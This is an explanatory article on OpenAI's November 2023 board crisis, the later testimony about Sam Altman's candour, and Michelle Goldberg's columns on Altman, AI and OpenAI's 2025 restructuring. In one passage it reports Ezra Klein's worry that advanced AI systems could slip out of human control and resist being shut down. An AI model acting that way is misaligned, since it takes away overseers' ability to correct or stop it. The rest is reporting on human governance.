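# Michelle Goldberg on Sam Altman and OpenAI, and the board crisis of November 2023

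## The firing and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

Michelle Goldberg, an opinion columnist at The New York Times, appears not to have written a column about the five days in November 2023 when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back. She wrote about Altman later, and readers need to know about the crisis to judge those columns.

OpenAI, based in San Francisco, makes ChatGPT, the chatbot whose release in November 2022 set off the current boom in artificial intelligence. Altman founded the company in 2015 with Elon Musk and others. By late 2023 investors valued it at $80 billion or more, but four board members, none of whom answered to those investors, could dismiss him as chief executive.

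### A board that owed investors nothing

OpenAI began as a charity whose founders promised to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, for everyone's benefit. They also considered a government project and an ordinary venture-backed startup, but they did not want a single profit-seeking company to control AGI, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, a newsletter column from the Monday of the crisis. They set out to raise $1 billion, but within four years they had learned that this would not go far in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots. So in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. Microsoft put in $1 billion at first and committed about $13 billion in all.

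Investors in the subsidiary got no votes, and the nonprofit kept full control of it. OpenAI told investors on its website that they might lose everything and should view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", a warning that Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* quoted during the crisis. Shareholders in an ordinary company elect the directors and can replace them, but OpenAI's directors chose one another. According to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, bylaws from January 2016 let a majority of the board add or remove members, and the board was "answerable only to itself". The majority could act by written consent, without a formal meeting.

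Three directors had left during 2023 without being replaced, leaving six. Three of the six worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and chair of the board; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* highlighted that a majority on a six-seat board was four. Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner voted to remove Altman.

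The directors had the legal power to fire Altman, but they did not control the employees or computers that OpenAI depended on. Fortune (2023) quoted the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, who granted that the directors could technically go on running OpenAI forever. But if everyone left to join Altman at Microsoft, Levine asked, "then what is the point of continuing to control OpenAI?" Microsoft also owned the computers and could withhold the computing power behind OpenAI's products, an option that another Fortune article (2023) called its bigger trump card.

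### Five days

On Friday 17 November, at about noon in San Francisco, the directors told Altman on a video call that he was fired. He had a few minutes' notice, and Microsoft had about one minute. OpenAI (2023) announced that a board review had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the directors in their work. The board named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to remain an employee. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers also resigned.

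Investors spent Saturday pressing for Altman's return. The directors agreed in principle to resign but let the deadline pass. On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati, who had replaced Altman, was trying to rehire him. The board responded by replacing her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming site Twitch and OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. The directors had also met Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever confirmed those talks in court in 2026 (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, turned the idea down.

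Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group, and that there would be jobs for their colleagues. This gave OpenAI's staff leverage, because they could now leave together for the company that already supplied their computers. On Monday they threatened in a letter to do so unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. More than 500 had signed when the first reports appeared. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 (97 percent) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), though other counts differ by a name or two.

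In the letter, employees accused the directors of negotiating in bad faith. The most damaging passage, which Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduced, alleged that the directors had told OpenAI's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That is a defensible reading of their duties, because the purpose of the charity they directed is safe AGI and not the survival of a business, but it was a ruinous thing to tell 770 people about their employer. Sutskever himself signed the letter and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

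The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday, and by Wednesday 22 November Altman was chief executive again. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, also joined. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct. Microsoft, which had learned of the firing a minute before it was announced, gained a non-voting observer's seat.

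### The board's reasons

At the time, the directors gave one reason for removing Altman, a lack of candour, but no example of it. Sutskever told staff that the removal was necessary to make sure OpenAI built AGI that benefits all of humanity, and some employees took this to mean that Altman had been moving too fast. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, then told them that the decision had nothing to do with "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety or security/privacy practices", and attributed it to a breakdown in communication. After his appointment on Sunday, Shear wrote that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was completely different, but he did not say what it was. Platformer judged that these statements together "all but" exonerated Altman, and staff understandably concluded that the board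 had no case.

Press reports soon pointed to a dispute over safety, which Shear had ruled out as the reason for the firing. Sutskever was reportedly unhappy with how fast OpenAI was releasing new products, especially the custom chatbots that Altman had unveiled at a developer conference eleven days before the firing. Reuters reported that researchers had warned the board about a breakthrough called Q*, a system that could do grade-school mathematics, though other outlets soon disputed that this had contributed to the firing. Altman was also seeking billions of dollars for a separate company that would make AI chips. This was an obvious conflict of interest for the head of a charity with a duty of caution, regardless of what he had told the board about it.

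Altman and Toner also quarrelled over a paper she published with two colleagues at Georgetown in October 2023. *Decoding Intentions* examined how governments and companies can make their promises about AI credible. It criticised OpenAI over the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and praised Anthropic's approach. Altman reportedly complained to Toner that the paper could cause trouble while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, was investigating how OpenAI collected data. In a normal company Altman would have had a strong point, since a director does not usually publish criticism of the firm and praise for its competitor. It is less clear whether the same rule binds a director whose duty is to humanity, and OpenAI had never settled that question.

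Toner gave a fuller account in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said Altman had not told the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT, and directors found out on Twitter. She also said he had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's startup fund and had given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Two executives, according to Toner, had described "psychological abuse" to the board and brought screenshots of what they regarded as lying and manipulation.

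This account can be reconciled with Shear's statement. Shear denied a specific disagreement on safety, such as a fight over whether to release a model. Toner said directors could not rely on what the chief executive told them, about safety among other things. Directors who meet a few times a year depend on management for nearly everything they know, so a complaint about candour is also a complaint that they could not supervise safety. The popular story that a cautious board stopped a dangerous product has much less support.

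### The dispute over effective altruism

Many commentators attributed the firing to the directors' philosophy, effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Part of the movement gives priority to catastrophic risks from AI. Its reputation was already poor. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and the movement's most famous donor, had been convicted of fraud earlier that month.

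Two of the four directors who voted against Altman had ties to effective altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement, which gave OpenAI at least $30 million in its early years and paid $55 million to set up the Georgetown centre that employed her. She had taken over the board seat of Holden Karnofsky, an Open Philanthropy executive. McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, a charity that incubates effective-altruist projects. Three days after the firing, Understanding AI, which laid out most of these links, assumed that all four directors believed they were protecting humanity from superhuman AI. OpenAI had said before the crisis that none of its directors were effective altruists, which is hard to reconcile with Toner's and McCauley's histories.

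Vinod Khosla, whose firm was OpenAI's first venture investor, made the harshest attack. In an opinion piece for The Information, he wrote that the board members' "religion of 'effective altruism'" and its misapplication could have delayed free doctors for everyone and near-free tutors for every child. He also mocked Toner's job title as the sort that gives a false sense of understanding how companies innovate. Khosla had a large financial interest in the outcome, and his argument relies on a general belief that good founders do far more good than bad ones do harm. He offered no evidence about what Altman had told the board.

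The journalist Garrison Lovely responded to a related charge from the news site Semafor that effective altruists were better on message boards than in boardrooms. Semafor had counted D'Angelo among the directors with deep ties to effective altruism. In *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, Lovely found little evidence for this beyond D'Angelo's acquaintance with Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funds Open Philanthropy, and a seat on the board of Moskovitz's software company. None of the long-standing effective altruists Lovely asked thought D'Angelo was one. Toner's name appeared 87 times on the movement's main online forum, McCauley's 24 times and D'Angelo's never. Lovely also argued that inexperience could hardly explain the mess, because half of those who fired Altman were senior executives at multibillion-dollar companies they had co-founded. But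 Lovely conceded that the movement would benefit from respecting experience more.

Lovely's argument is stronger, because Toner and McCauley had only two of the four votes they needed. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, reported Toner's 2026 court testimony that the affair began when Sutskever came to her with his own concerns. Sutskever feared advanced AI, but Altman had publicly said he did too, and nobody took that as proof that he was an effective altruist. Effective altruism probably shaped how Toner and McCauley understood their duty, and perhaps their willingness to see OpenAI shrink or merge, but it does not explain the complaint against Altman.

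### What came out afterwards

The law firm WilmerHale conducted the investigation that Altman had accepted. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the investigation had found Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal". That wording is narrow, since boards often dismiss chief executives whose conduct does not require it. Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors. OpenAI published no report, and in April 2026 The New Yorker reported that none had ever been written, which surprised many employees. Altman told the magazine he believed that the directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings on the findings; a person with direct knowledge of the matter called this "an absolute, outright lie". The blogger thezvi, who quotes these passages at length in *OpenAI #16*, concludes that the inquiry looked only for specific crimes and was "mostly fake". That verdict is partisan,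 but without a written report OpenAI has little evidence to rebut it.

The New Yorker article, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, drew on interviews with more than a hundred people, including Altman. Farrow and Marantz had also seen the memos that Sutskever compiled for the board in 2023, which by their count contained about 70 pages of internal messages and documents. Sutskever said in a deposition that his document ran to 52 pages. They found a long run of smaller incidents rather than one decisive secret. Altman had allegedly offered the same job to two people, told contradictory stories about who would appear on a live stream, and misstated safety requirements. In a more serious episode, Microsoft had let people in India use an early ChatGPT before the mandatory safety review was complete. According to the passage that thezvi quotes, Altman did not mention this during hours of briefing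 the board. As McCauley left the meeting, an employee told her about it.

In *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, a WNYC Studios interview about the article, Farrow resisted the more lurid descriptions of Altman and described him as a people-pleaser who tells each group what it wants to hear. Altman has acknowledged some problems of this kind and says he has changed. Farrow also criticized the old board, which he thought had been neither strategic nor transparent.

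Witnesses covered much of the same material under oath a few weeks later. Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018 and now owns a competing AI company, had sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, accusing them of abandoning the charity's founding purpose. His demands included $150 billion in damages, payable to the nonprofit, and the removal of Altman and Brockman. The case, *Musk v. Altman*, went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. By then, the 2025 restructuring had turned OpenAI's commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as returns.

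Toner testified that there had been "no one single cause" for the firing but a pattern of behaviour relating to "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". Sutskever confirmed that he had written of a "consistent pattern of lying". He had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters, and had prepared his document at the board's request. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) quotes Murati's recorded deposition, in which she described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She also said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews safety before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered no, according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026).

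These witnesses are not neutral, since Sutskever and Murati both run AI companies that compete with OpenAI, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats in the affair. But Sutskever also testified that he held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, which gave him a financial reason to speak well of Altman. Altman denied the charge and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He said there had been misunderstandings in 2023, but "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

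On 18 May 2026 the jury unanimously found for the defendants because Musk had sued after the legal time limit, so it did not have to choose between these accounts. The verdict left open whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose, and the court was never asked to decide whether the directors had been right about Altman. A lawyer quoted in Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* said the trial had not settled how much freedom a nonprofit has to restructure after making commitments to donors and the public. Musk said he would appeal.

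### Three readings of the crisis

Some critics thought the crisis showed that money had prevailed over oversight. Scientific American's opinion piece *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* described at the time a nonprofit "defanged by a conspiracy of extremely rich people who didn't like its personnel decisions". Investors did campaign for Altman, and Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat believable. But "conspiracy" is too strong a word for a revolt that 97 percent of the workforce joined openly. The staff had their own reasons, some of them financial, because the firing had put at risk a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Toner has said that many also feared retaliation if they did not back Altman. The number of signatures is therefore poor evidence of what employees thought of his honesty, and most of them had not seen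 Sutskever's memos.

Others hold that the directors had a defensible case for firing Altman but undermined it by handling the firing badly. They gave no examples of his alleged lack of candour and did not prepare Microsoft or the staff, and within two days their own interim chief was working against them. Governance experts made similar criticisms to Fortune (2023) that week, without taking a view on whether Altman deserved to go. Later evidence has favoured this reading. Several senior colleagues have since given sworn testimony that supports the directors' one public sentence about candour, but almost nobody defends how they handled the firing.

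Khosla and the employees who wrote the staff letter thought the decision itself was wrong, and a version of that view is still consistent with the testimony, because a chief executive can be evasive and still be essential to the organisation's survival. Murati, who had complained about Altman, said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if he had not come back, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report on a Bloomberg conference. Sutskever gave a similar reason for changing his mind.

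These views differ on whether the firing would have lasted if the board had prepared better and explained it honestly. Platformer wrote that the board "was never going to win a fight with him", however well it communicated. That may be too fatalistic, since the directors never tried publishing their reasons. Still, Sutskever and Murati had made much of the case against Altman themselves and knew it better than almost anyone, and within three days both wanted him back.

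## What Goldberg wrote in 2023 and 2024

While Altman negotiated his return to OpenAI, Goldberg was writing about the war in Gaza and the quarrels it had started among American liberals. She has been an opinion columnist at the Times since 2017, and she writes from the left about politics, culture and the American right. According to her PEN World Voices festival biography, *Michelle Goldberg*, she and several colleagues shared a Pulitzer Prize for Public Service for their coverage of sexual harassment at work. She has also written books on Christian nationalism, on reproductive rights around the world and on the Russian yoga teacher Indra Devi.

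Goldberg has written about authoritarianism in the United States for two decades. Her first book, *Kingdom Coming* (2006), traced the roots of the Christian nationalist movement, and she told the Brooklyn Eagle in *Michelle Goldberg draws inspiration from Brooklyn* that she had seen echoes of fascism in the movement even then. This background is relevant to her later columns because Altman first appears in them as a donor to Donald Trump.

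### The columns of late 2023

The Times keeps a list of each columnist's work. An archived copy of Goldberg's list from July 2024 has entries for November and December 2023 on Elon Musk and antisemitism, campus speech, Gaza, abortion law, and the left-wing members of Congress known as the Squad. Another is about George Santos, the New York congressman whom the House expelled that December. None of the entries is about OpenAI.

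The copy comes from a mirror site, not the Times itself, but several of the columns survive elsewhere and match it. On 17 November, the Friday the board fired Altman, the paper published *The War in Gaza Is Splintering the Democratic Party* (2023). Goldberg had gone to a breakfast that Jamaal Bowman, a Squad member from New York, held for Jewish constituents angry about his views on Israel. In a passage about campaign money, not effective altruism, she mentioned that one pro-Israel group had taken funds from "the disgraced crypto king Sam Bankman-Fried".

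In early December, Goldberg called George Santos a pure product of Trump's party and argued that rule-breaking was central to Trump's appeal, in *Farewell to George Santos, the perfect MAGA Republican*. The same week she defended the free speech of anti-Israel protesters, and then wrote about the congressional hearing at which three university presidents would not say that calls for genocide broke their rules. In the version the Star Tribune reprinted, she argued that the presidents had done badly but had also walked into a trap. She discussed the hearing on WNYC radio, in *College Presidents' Responses to Antisemitism on Campus*, where the host introduced her by mentioning her columns on Israel and free speech.

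The list gives each column only a one-line summary, so Goldberg could have mentioned Altman in passing without it showing there. It also leaves out television, podcasts and social media, and Goldberg is a regular contributor to the cable news channel MS NOW, formerly MSNBC. There is no known broadcast, podcast or post in which she discussed OpenAI, Altman or effective altruism that winter, though much cable television has no searchable transcript. It is fairly safe to conclude that she wrote no column about the crisis, but the evidence that she never commented on it is much weaker.

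Her silence can't be read as a judgment on the board crisis either. She spent the week on Gaza, and the war was dividing the party she writes about most. She didn't ignore the technology industry altogether, since she wrote about Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, but judging by the list, her subject there was antisemitism.

### Two colleagues who did write about it

Two other Times columnists took up the crisis, and they judged it differently. Their views are their own and are no guide to Goldberg's.

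In *The Unsettling Lesson of the OpenAI Mess* (2023), written on the day Altman's return became official, Ezra Klein reported that the best explanation he had heard for the firing was the board's own. By that account, Altman had made it hard for the directors to control the for-profit company, partly through what he told them and when, and partly through the pace of product launches and commercial contracts. Klein attributed to Helen Toner the remark that destroying OpenAI would be consistent with its mission, while the staff letter had attributed it to the directors as a group. "I don't know whether the board was right to fire Altman," he wrote, and he added that it had made no public case that would justify the decision.

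Klein cared more about what the failed firing implied for AI in general. OpenAI's founders had given a nonprofit board the power to stop the company, and when the directors used that power, Microsoft offered the staff jobs. "The for-profit proved it can just reconstitute itself elsewhere," Klein wrote. He concluded that restraining AI was a job for governments, and praised President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October. But he doubted that governments would find it much easier. Regulators would have to act before any harm had occurred, perhaps based on company data they could not publish, while other countries tried to lure the companies away. He saw no reason to think anyone could shut AI systems down if they kept improving exponentially and began to slip out of human control.

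This argument has a gap, because the crisis did not directly test the "off switch" Klein had in mind. The directors tried to replace a chief executive, and never tried to switch off a model or cancel a product. Still, a board that wanted to halt a model would have faced the same employees and the same investor, and would probably have had even less support from its own senior staff. Klein's account of the reasons for the firing has held up well. Toner's 2026 testimony about Altman's candour and resistance to oversight is close to what Klein reported within days of the firing.

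He also did not believe it at first when he heard from both sides that safety had not been the cause. *The OpenAI Affair and the Nature of Business* (2023), a blog post from 2 December, quotes him agreeing on a podcast with the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton that Altman and the directors had clearly fallen out over something else.

Maureen Dowd was less cautious in *OpenAI, Elon Musk (who's the good guy), and the coming apocalypse*, which a Pittsburgh newspaper reprinted on 5 December 2023. She compared OpenAI to an episode of *The Twilight Zone* in which aliens bring a book called "To Serve Man" that turns out to be a cookbook. Dowd had interviewed OpenAI's founders in 2016, when Ilya Sutskever told her, "We are explicitly not trying to enrich ourselves." She thought that by 2023 Altman was more interested in investors than in danger. She found the crisis both farcical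 and frightening because she thought it left everyone "at the mercy of Silicon Valley boys with their toys".

Dowd admitted that no outsiders yet knew what had happened. She suggested that Altman might have reduced Sutskever's role at the company, or that some advance in the technology might have frightened the board. Klein's sources rejected the second explanation, the popular story about a dangerous breakthrough, and later testimony has done little to support it. Her column is generous to Musk, who she says lost sleep over the danger of AI. She does not mention that he had started a competing AI company earlier that year, which gave him a commercial as well as a moral reason to attack Altman.

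Klein and Dowd both thought the episode showed how little anyone outside the industry could do to restrain it. Klein blamed the structure of companies and markets, while Dowd mostly blamed the character of the men in charge.

### "The Great Capitulation"

About a year later, Altman appeared in Goldberg's column *The Great Capitulation* (2024), published on 16 December, six weeks after Trump won his second presidential election. That day Trump had boasted about recent visits from Tim Cook of Apple and Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google. "In this term, everyone wants to be my friend," he said, and Goldberg wrote that for once he wasn't exaggerating. She argued that many of the most influential people in America seemed to have lost any will to resist him while he turned the country into "the sort of authoritarian oligarchy he admires".

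She built the case from recent events, some of which carry much more weight than others. ABC News's settlement of a defamation suit by Trump shocked her most. A jury had found Trump liable for sexually abusing the writer E. Jean Carroll, and the anchor George Stephanopoulos had said on air that it found him "liable for rape". The judge in Carroll's case had written that what Trump did was rape as many people commonly understand the word, though not under New York's narrow criminal definition. Goldberg therefore thought the suit absurdly weak, but ABC agreed to give $15 million to Trump's future presidential library or museum, pay $1 million in legal fees and publish a statement of regret. She also cited another public concession by a news organisation, the Los Angeles Times, whose owner, Patrick Soon-Shiong, had killed an editorial critical of Trump's cabinet choices.

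Other examples came from government. Christopher Wray had agreed to leave the FBI before the end of his term so that Trump would not have to fire him. Several Democrats had offered to work with Musk on cutting federal spending. The Biden administration, still in office, had so far declined to renew legal protection for some migrants whom Trump might deport.

Goldberg mentioned Altman in part of one sentence. After describing Mark Zuckerberg's visit to Trump's Florida club, she wrote that Zuckerberg had pledged a million dollars to the inauguration, as had Altman and Amazon. (According to the Associated Press, the money credited to Zuckerberg came from his company, Meta.) She did not mention the board crisis, OpenAI's nonprofit or Altman's honesty.

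Goldberg wrote that some people were giving in because they lacked the will to fight or thought it futile, which she considered not unreasonable. But "our tech overlords", as she called them, seemed to welcome the new order. Many of them had hated "wokeness" and resented both their employees' demands and the Biden administration's attempts to regulate cryptocurrency and AI, which she called "two industries with the potential to cause deep and lasting social harm". She thought some chief executives had never held firm convictions and could switch from supporting racial equity to wearing a red MAGA hat without much trouble.

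Some parts of that description fit Altman better than others. He owed his job to a revolt by his own staff, so he had less reason than most chief executives to resent assertive employees. The part about regulation fits him better, because federal agencies were investigating OpenAI at the time. Goldberg did not say which of these motives, if any, she thought he had.

The column shows that by the end of 2024 Goldberg distrusted the political power of technology executives and thought AI needed outside restraint. She worried about wealthy men backing an authoritarian president and about social harm from an industry that wanted fewer rules. This doesn't show that she supported OpenAI's old board. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, which is also funded by a technology fortune, so a general suspicion of such money could apply to either side.

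*'Everyone wants to be my friend'*, a summary of the column on the left-leaning site AlterNet, repeated most of her examples but left out Altman, who was a minor figure in the column. But her larger point soon became common among Democrats. In his farewell speech a month later, Biden warned that an "oligarchy" of extreme wealth and power was forming in America.

### Altman's million dollars

An OpenAI spokesperson had confirmed the pledge on 13 December, a day after Meta announced its own. The headline on Fortune's *Sam Altman says Trump will ‘lead our country’* (2024) attributed the gift to OpenAI, but the Associated Press report described a personal donation, and Goldberg also attributed it to Altman. Altman explained the donation by saying that Trump would "lead our country into the age of AI" and that he was "eager to support his efforts to ensure America stays ahead".

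In January two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Michael Bennet, wrote to Altman and the heads of six other companies about their gifts. They feared that the donors were trying to "cozy up to the incoming Trump administration" to avoid scrutiny, limit regulation and buy favour. Their press release, *Warren, Bennet Question Big Tech CEOs on Million-Dollar Gifts* (2025), lists each company's official business before the government. For OpenAI, it lists a Federal Trade Commission investigation into harm to consumers and a Securities and Exchange Commission investigation into whether the company had misled investors.

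Altman posted the letter online with the comment "funny, they never sent me one of these for contributing to democrats". He added that the contribution was personal and that the questions confused him, because his company had made no decision. The Hill's *Sam Altman claps back at Senate inquiry into Trump inaugural fund donation* describes him as a longtime Democratic donor.

He had a point about the questions. The senators had sent much the same letter to everyone, and they asked when "your company" decided to give and whether its board had consented, according to the copies published by Elizabeth Warren's Senate office (2025). Those questions fit a company like Amazon better than a person donating his own money. But a president who is grateful to Altman can help OpenAI even if Altman paid personally, and Altman's own explanation was about AI policy, which is OpenAI's business. The company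 also spoke for him when Axios asked about the senators' letter. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that "Sam" looked forward to working with Trump and his administration, according to *OpenAI's Altman responds to Dem letter demanding he explain Trump donation* (2025).

The libertarian magazine Reason offered a different explanation for the industry's turn towards Trump. *The Tech Bros Love Trump Because the Democrats Pushed Them Away* argues that years of support for liberal causes had given technology executives almost no protection. Congress had repeatedly summoned Zuckerberg, and Biden had accused Facebook of "killing people" over its handling of posts. Goldberg also wrote that the executives had chafed under Biden's regulators, but the two accounts differ on whether the regulators were right. Neither piece says much about Altman in particular.

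It is reasonable to guess that Altman donated to gain influence, and the run of near-identical gifts within a few weeks makes this more likely. But executives who feared Trump, or who thought they owed a new president some courtesy, would probably have given in the same way. Altman also had a possible reason of his own. Musk was suing to stop OpenAI from becoming a more fully for-profit business and had just secured a prominent role advising Trump, although Altman said he was "not that worried" about Musk's influence. A year later Goldberg wrote that Altman had allied himself with Trump, a stronger claim than a single donation can support. The senators had also asked each company to list any communications with Trump's transition team about the gifts. An answer would have been better evidence of motive than the donation, but Altman did not give one in his post.

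## Goldberg's December 2025 column on AI, Altman and OpenAI

A year after "The Great Capitulation", Goldberg devoted a whole column to AI, including three paragraphs on Altman. The Times headline was "An Anti-A.I. Movement Is Coming. Which Party Will Lead It?", and a newspaper in Everett, Washington, reprinted the column on 31 December as *Which party will lead the fight to rein in AI?* (2025). Goldberg mentions neither the board crisis nor effective altruism. She discloses that the Times is suing OpenAI, alleging that it trained its chatbots on the paper's articles without permission. The column appears to be her fullest statement on OpenAI or Altman, as she does not seem to have returned to either in her 2026 columns.

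### The argument

Goldberg begins with Matt Walsh, a right-wing pundit she disagrees with about "basically everything". Walsh had written in November that people were "sleepwalking into a dystopia", and on AI she thinks he is right. She grants that the technology has good uses, especially in medicine, where it may be better than people at identifying some cancers on scans. She then lists its harms. Students use it to plagiarise, and an AI country musician has topped a Billboard chart. Jobs are disappearing, and looking for one has become demoralising. Fake videos warp people's sense of reality. Data centres harm the environment and raise electricity prices. Chatbots appear to induce psychosis in some users and have encouraged suicide. Governments and companies can watch people on an astonishing scale.

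She makes these claims quickly and with little evidence. Few teachers would dispute the one about plagiarism, but economists were still arguing in late 2025 about how many jobs AI had destroyed.

Goldberg then asks what people get in return. Altman had promised in June that "the rate of new wonders being achieved will be immense", and that by 2035 humanity might solve high-energy physics one year and start colonising space the next. She notes that the most prominent ChatGPT announcements of 2025 included "custom porn and an in-app shopping feature".

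Goldberg anticipates the reply that people have often dreaded new technologies and looked silly later. She argues that AI is more like the nuclear bomb than the printing press, because its creators saw from the start how destructive it could be and still felt "desperate to beat competitors to the punch". As evidence, she cites a 2015 email from Altman to Musk, which she found in Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. She then accuses Altman of restructuring OpenAI into a for-profit company in 2025 and of allying himself with Trump, who had just signed an executive order meant to override state AI laws.

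The rest of the column is about party politics. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, had proposed an AI bill of rights, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a moratorium on new data centres. But Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, was courting the industry, and Amazon planned to spend at least $20 billion on data centres in his state. Seventy-one percent of respondents to an Emerson College poll thought AI posed a threat to humanity. Goldberg ends by asking which party will speak for people who want to restrict AI, and whether public hostility to it "even matters given all the money behind it".

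### The 2015 email

The email came out in Musk's lawsuit, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it in full. Altman wrote it on the evening of 25 May 2015, about half a year before he and Musk launched OpenAI. He thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator, the startup incubator he then ran, should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". The technology would belong "to the world via some sort of nonprofit", and the people working on it would get "startup-like compensation if it works". He added, "Obviously we'd comply with/aggressively support all regulation." Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

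Goldberg writes that Altman wanted the dangerous technology to belong to a nonprofit "supportive of aggressive government regulation". This is broadly accurate, but she leaves out the email's line about Google, which is its best support for her claim about racing, and its proposal on pay. Altman's first idea already combined a nonprofit with startup rewards, roughly what OpenAI built in 2019, so the contrast between the idealist of 2015 and the businessman of 2025 is less sharp than she suggests. She also changes the meaning of "aggressive", because Altman offered to support regulation aggressively, whatever it required, but did not say that regulation should be tough.

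His actual promise was rash, and OpenAI has had trouble living up to it. According to Fortune (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, accused the company of using intimidation to undermine SB 53, California's AI transparency law, while legislators were still debating it. He also said OpenAI had used its legal fight with Musk as a pretext to go after critics. Calvin is an interested party, since OpenAI had implied that Musk was secretly funding Encode. Still, he would not have become an opponent if OpenAI had aggressively supported all regulation.

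The same court filings include an exchange from September 2017 that Goldberg does not use. Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they had not "been able to fully trust your judgements", partly because his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. Musk, who was also negotiating, threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to staying. The next morning Altman wrote that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" With Musk's funding at risk, he had good reason to say this whether or not he believed it.

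### Did OpenAI become a for-profit company?

OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary, created in 2019, capped what investors and employees could earn, and any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit. In December 2024, OpenAI (2024) published a plan to remove both the cap and the nonprofit's control. The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own some of the shares and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science.

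OpenAI's reason was that it needed more money than it had imagined, and investors at that scale wanted conventional shares. It also objected that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission. The same restriction had allowed the directors to fire Altman in 2023 without asking Microsoft.

If that plan had gone through, Goldberg's sentence would have been nearly accurate. But state attorneys general supervise charities, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, legally represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit, who are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She had opened a review in October 2024 and worked on it with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit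 would keep control, citing its talks with the two offices as a reason. Altman told employees in a letter that OpenAI "is not a normal company and never will be", and that it was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock", which meant removing the cap. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, said nothing had really changed, according to Garrison Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete.

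The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the new company, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

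The Foundation owns only 26 percent of the company but controls it through a special class of stock that gives it sole power to appoint directors. It can also remove them. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the Foundation's written approval before the company changes its mission or sells its material assets. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Delaware obtained much the same terms.

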